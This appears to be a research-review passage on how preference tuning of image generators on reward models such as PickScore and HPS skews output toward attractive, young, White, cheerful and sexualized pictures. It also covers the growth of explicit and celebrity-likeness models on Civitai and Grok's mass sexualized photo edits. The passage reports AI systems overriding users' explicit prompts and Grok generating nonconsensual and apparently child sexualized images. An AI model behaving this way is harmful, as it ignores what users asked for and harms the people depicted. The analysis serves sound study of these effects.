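Outsiders can learn much more about image generators than about companion apps. Many image models are free to download, as are several of the reward models developers use to tune them, so researchers can compare a model's pictures before and after tuning. Studies of companion apps lack this kind of comparison.

### From choosing pictures to training on the choices

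Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture that fits the prompt appears. Much of the work on tuning them relies on three collections of human choices from 2023. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) collected more than 500,000 choices through a web app in which people typed a prompt and picked the better of two pictures. For ImageReward, annotators rated pictures for how well they matched the prompt, for visual fidelity and for harmlessness, then ranked them. Annotators also ranked pictures for the Human Preference Score (HPS), whose second version drew on 798,090 choices, according to *BalancedDPO* (2025). Researchers used each collection to train a reward model, and the one for Pick-a-Pic is called PickScore.

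Developers can train a generator to earn higher scores from one of these reward models. Diffusion-DPO removed the need for a reward model by applying direct preference optimization to pairs of pictures. Among newer methods, *FestDPO* (2026) adapts direct preference optimization to generators that need only a few steps, while *BalancedDPO* trains on several scores at once. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) treats tuning as a game between models, which suits preferences that don't form a consistent ranking. Other methods, such as DanceGRPO and FlowGRPO, use reinforcement learning.

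These methods usually learn one set of preferences for all users. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead learns each user's preferences. Its tests on real choices used the 631 Pick-a-Pic users who had made the most comparisons.

A technique called ReNO adjusts the generator's starting noise, but not the generator itself, until the finished picture scores higher on a reward model. Researchers who audit reward models often use ReNO because it quickly reveals which image features raise the score. It doesn't show how much a generator's output would change if a developer trained the generator on that score.

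### Prettier faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and then rate how attractive each face was. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, people tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. They did this whether they were asked about image quality or aesthetic preference, but more strongly for aesthetic preference. Ranking may explain part of this link, since a person who has just ranked a face first may then rate it as more attractive.

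The researchers used these choices to simulate a public leaderboard. AI-generated faces that were much more attractive than the real faces led by 124 points, enough to win about two-thirds of comparisons. When the real faces were slightly more attractive, the real faces led by 12 points. A company could therefore climb a leaderboard by making its faces more attractive without otherwise improving its images.

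Mannering and colleagues trained one generator on HPS and another on PickScore, and produced 5,000 pictures after each of three passes through the training data. In both cases, a separate model trained to judge attractiveness gave the faces higher average scores as training continued. The faces also became younger and more often female.

This experiment is one of the clearest cases of tuning that keeps moving images in one direction, but its reward model stayed fixed. Nobody asked people for new choices after each pass, so the experiment can't show what happens once users are used to prettier faces. The attractiveness scores were also approaching the top of their scale, which would hide any further change.

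The preference for attractive faces can override the prompt. When asked for an unattractive face, the generator PixArt-α produced faces with an average attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of ReNO with HPS as the reward, the average for the same prompt was 0.87. A second generator's average rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) reports that people find generated faces more attractive than real ones. That result alone doesn't show that preference training is responsible, because generators learn from published photographs, which tend to be flattering. The comparisons of models before and after preference training are better evidence.

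Mannering and colleagues also tested a correction that adjusts each score according to how attractive the face is. For one generator's pictures, the correction cut the correlation between attractiveness and score from 0.33 to 0.09. It resembles the deduction that Shapira and colleagues proposed for sycophancy, and both depend on a reliable detector for the unwanted trait.

### Happier and more polished pictures

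Attractive faces are one part of a broader shift toward pleasant pictures. In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) rewrote 300 ordinary prompts to ask for qualities that most people dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colors or a gloomy mood. They made a picture from each original and each rewritten prompt, then checked which of the two the reward models scored higher for the rewritten prompt. To determine which picture fit that prompt better, they used a language model that agreed closely with human raters.

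The table compares these results with the correlations that Mannering and colleagues found when they edited faces to look more or less attractive.

| Reward model | Whose choices it learned from | Correlation of score with attractiveness | How often it scored the better-fitting picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Web users, choosing what they preferred | 0.64 | 85% |
| ImageReward | Annotators, judging fit, fidelity and harmlessness | 0.30 | 76% |
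| HPS, version 2.1 | Annotators, judging appeal, fit and quality | 0.68 | 57% |
| HPS, version 3 | Annotators selected for agreeing with professional artists | 0.52 | 38% |

CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and has no preference training, got 91% right. PickScore and HPS version 2.1 both started from CLIP, so their lower figures suggest that preference training damaged an ability the model already had. The damage varied a lot, and HPS version 3 did worse than chance. Its developers had kept only the comparisons on which annotators almost all agreed, which removed most evidence of unusual tastes.

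On a scale of roughly 0 to 15, the same version of HPS scored clean generated pictures 5.9 points higher than real photographs that deliberately used blur, grain or harsh exposure, even when the prompt asked for those effects. Guo and colleagues also suspect that another reward model, VisionReward, overrates brightness and could penalize muted colors. Their suspicion is a reason to expect more saturated pictures, but it doesn't show that saturation is rising.

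Tuning also made the emotions in pictures more positive. Guo and colleagues used several generators to make pictures of happy, sad, frightened and angry people, and used another model to score how clearly each face showed the requested emotion, from 0 to 1. They compared Flux Dev, a widely used generator, with DanceFlux, a version tuned further on HPS and CLIP scores.

| Requested emotion | Flux Dev | DanceFlux |
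|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Sad | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Frightened | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Angry | 0.51 | 0.27 |

Anger and fear became weaker even when users explicitly asked for them, which is fairly strong evidence against the idea that preference training makes every kind of content more intense. The pictures did become more extreme in their cheerfulness, much as OpenAI's overoptimized model steered stories toward weddings.

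Krea, another version of Flux, did better, scoring 0.65 for anger and 0.60 for happiness. Its developers started from a less processed model and tuned it to their own taste, partly to avoid a typical AI look. The result fits the view that the choice of feedback matters, though Krea may also have kept its range because its developers tuned it less heavily.

### Race, sex and sexualized pictures

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ReNO to look for changes that the prompt hadn't requested. They raised the scores of pictures of people in various occupations, using prompts that didn't mention race or sex. With HPS as the reward, an average of 89% of the people who hadn't looked White at the start looked White by the end, according to an automated classifier. The figure was 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. CLIP isn't trained on preferences, so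 part of this loss of variety probably comes from the data that models learn from before preference training.

ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men, whereas the generators that Mannering and colleagues trained produced more women. The prompts may explain the difference, since one study used prompts for people at work and the other used prompts for portraits. A loss of variety can therefore favor either men or women, depending on the prompt and the score.

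To study sexualization, Abdel Magid and colleagues used ordinary prompts, such as a photo of a woman holding a cellphone. They compared how many pictures an automated classifier marked as "not safe for work" (NSFW) before and after optimization. Of the reward models they tested, PickScore caused the largest increase, averaging 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men.

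PickScore was trained on data from anonymous web users, which contained enough sexual material that *Pick-a-Pic* describes ongoing efforts to reduce it. ImageReward's annotators were told to consider harmlessness. ImageReward's weaker effect is what we would expect if the source of the feedback determines how sexual the output becomes, but this isn't a clean test because the two groups also judged different pictures.

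The gap between women and men may be partly a measurement error, because NSFW classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*). But Abdel Magid and colleagues also measured the share of each body that was bare skin. With PickScore, that share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

Sexualized pictures can have causes other than preference tuning. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), raters gave higher NSFW ratings to pictures made from prompts with negative descriptions, for men and women alike. A generator could have learned this association from its original training data. To isolate the effect of preferences, a developer could tune one copy of a generator on PickScore and another on ImageReward, then compare both with the untuned original on the same everyday prompts. Repeating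 the tuning with new user choices after each round would show whether a first increase in sexualized pictures leads to further increases.

### A loop with no audience

Pictures can also become more alike without anyone choosing between them. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2026), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected an image generator to a model that describes pictures, and used each description as the prompt for the next picture. They ran this loop 700 times for 100 rounds each, with varied starting prompts and seven levels of randomness.

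All the runs ended in one of about a dozen generic kinds of picture. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) lists moody city scenes, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes among them. The pattern also appeared with four generators and four describers, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures settled after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched suddenly to a different generic scene hundreds of rounds later.

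Nobody rated or picked anything in this loop, and neither model received any further training, so the experiment tests the effect of repetition rather than optimization. A description leaves out most of a picture's details, and the generator fills the gaps with whatever is most common in its training data. Hintze attributes the result largely to what people take pictures of.

The loop does offer a baseline for the collapse that theory predicts when developers retrain models on users' picks. If a product repeatedly feeds pictures back into a generator and its output narrows, some of the narrowing might have happened without user feedback. Researchers could rerun the loop with people choosing one of four pictures in each round. If those runs ended in more dramatic or more sexual pictures than runs with a random choice, the difference would come from people's preferences. The original runs ended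 in bland scenes, so repetition alone gives no reason to expect extreme ones.

### Civitai's shift toward explicit pictures

On Civitai, people share image models, small add-ons that teach a model a new style or subject, and the pictures they make. Wagner and Cetinic analyzed more than 40 million pictures posted there. The share that the site's ratings classed as NSFW rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The NSFW label covers some violent pictures as well as sexual ones.

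In an earlier article, Goldman's *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*, the company put the share of explicit pictures much lower, at under 20%, and said users were generating 3 million pictures a day. One possible reason for the gap is that researchers could count only posted pictures, and people may be more likely to post explicit ones.

Monthly totals in De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic (2024), *Civiverse*, show how the share rose during part of this period.

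| | October 2023 | April 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures posted | 405,920 | 1,853,760 | 4.6 times |
| NSFW share | 55% | 73% | |
| NSFW pictures (calculated) | about 224,000 | about 1,352,000 | 6.0 times |
| Other pictures (calculated) | about 182,000 | about 502,000 | 2.8 times |

The number of milder pictures almost tripled, but the number of explicit ones grew faster. The site may have attracted new users who wanted explicit material and couldn't make it elsewhere, in which case the average would have changed without anyone's taste becoming more extreme. Or existing users may have moved toward explicit pictures. Totals for the whole site can't distinguish these explanations.

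Civitai users can offer a small reward to anyone who makes a particular picture or add-on, and these requests provide some evidence about demand. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 requests from October 2023 to January 2025. The NSFW share rose steadily and passed half of each week's requests by September 2024. The average reward was $6.00 for NSFW requests and $5.30 for the rest, so higher pay is unlikely to explain much of the growth in explicit work.

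Requests are better evidence of what people want than views are, because the person has to describe something and offer to pay for it. They still don't prove that demand came before exposure, because someone who has spent months looking at a front page of explicit pictures may ask for different things than they would have on their first day.

The site could have encouraged the shift in several ways. Wagner and Cetinic cite *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that NSFW pictures get more social engagement. Users can tip creators and vote for models to feature in the site's generator. Creators may also copy popular tags to get noticed, much as Munger's YouTubers adapt to their audience.

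The most popular models had changed too. When Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most downloaded models with only the word "woman", they produced mostly nudes, while "man" often produced someone in professional clothes. Most of the ten were derived from standard models that showed a weaker version of the same bias. Downloads had acted as a kind of selection, without any central training on users' choices. But ten models are a small sample, and people may have downloaded these because they produced nudes.

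Civitai could separate the effect of its ranking from the effect of user demand by showing a random group of new users an unranked front page for several months. If their pictures and requests became as explicit as everyone else's, the ranking would not be responsible. Following people who joined in the same month would show whether individuals had changed or the site had gained different users.

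### Likenesses of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which users had downloaded about 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. In a closer check of roughly 2,000 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, another site for sharing models, 96% depicted women. Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from the site but could not control what people made after downloading a model.

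Uploads jumped in August 2024, when a developer released the more capable Flux family of models. Interest in pictures of celebrities probably didn't surge that month, so the jump suggests that better and easier tools let people act on an interest they already had. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, since tips for all the celebrity models came to about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model.

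A small group also uploaded a large share of the models. One person had uploaded 975, while almost half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. A few very active people can therefore raise a site's total a great deal without any change in what most users want.

Civitai prohibited paid requests for likenesses of real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found such requests afterward. In May 2025, Civitai extended its stricter policy to the whole site. People then uploaded deleted models to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The demand moved elsewhere, as it did when Parler closed, and files people had already downloaded kept circulating.

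### Grok's image editing

The best-known surge in sexualized AI pictures involved Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of Musk's social network X can address Grok in public posts and get public replies. In late 2025, users discovered that it would alter photographs to put people in bikinis, and Musk reposted such pictures of himself and others, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

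X introduced a photo-editing feature on December 29. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, then examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million pictures Grok produced through January 8. It classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about 3 million sexualized pictures in 11 days. The center also estimated that 23,000 pictures appeared to show children.

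The sampling error on the overall share is only about one percentage point, so the definition of "sexualized" is a larger source of uncertainty. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so its sampling error is around 20% in either direction. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports at least 1.8 million sexualized images, but that figure covers only women and a shorter period.

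X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions on undressing people on January 14, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app still undressed pictures of real people after X tightened its rules.

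Permission and ease of use explain this surge much better than preference training does. The pictures multiplied within days of a new feature, while drift through training would normally appear over successive versions of a model. Users also asked for these edits explicitly, whereas Meta's chatbots sent people pictures unprompted. Other users could see from public posts that the requests worked, so one successful edit could prompt many more.

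The demand was real, but the totals don't show that it grew more extreme. Many people may have wanted such pictures all along but had no equally easy way to make them. Others may have copied a joke they saw on X and lost interest a week later. Comparing each person's first request with their later ones would help distinguish a burst of new users from escalation by the same users.

Han and colleagues at Meta found that users rarely reward refusals, so preference training could still have contributed earlier by making Grok less likely to refuse. xAI could check this by giving the same prohibited requests to versions of Grok from before and after preference training, with the same safety rules and filters. If both refused equally often, preference training would not explain why Grok made the pictures.
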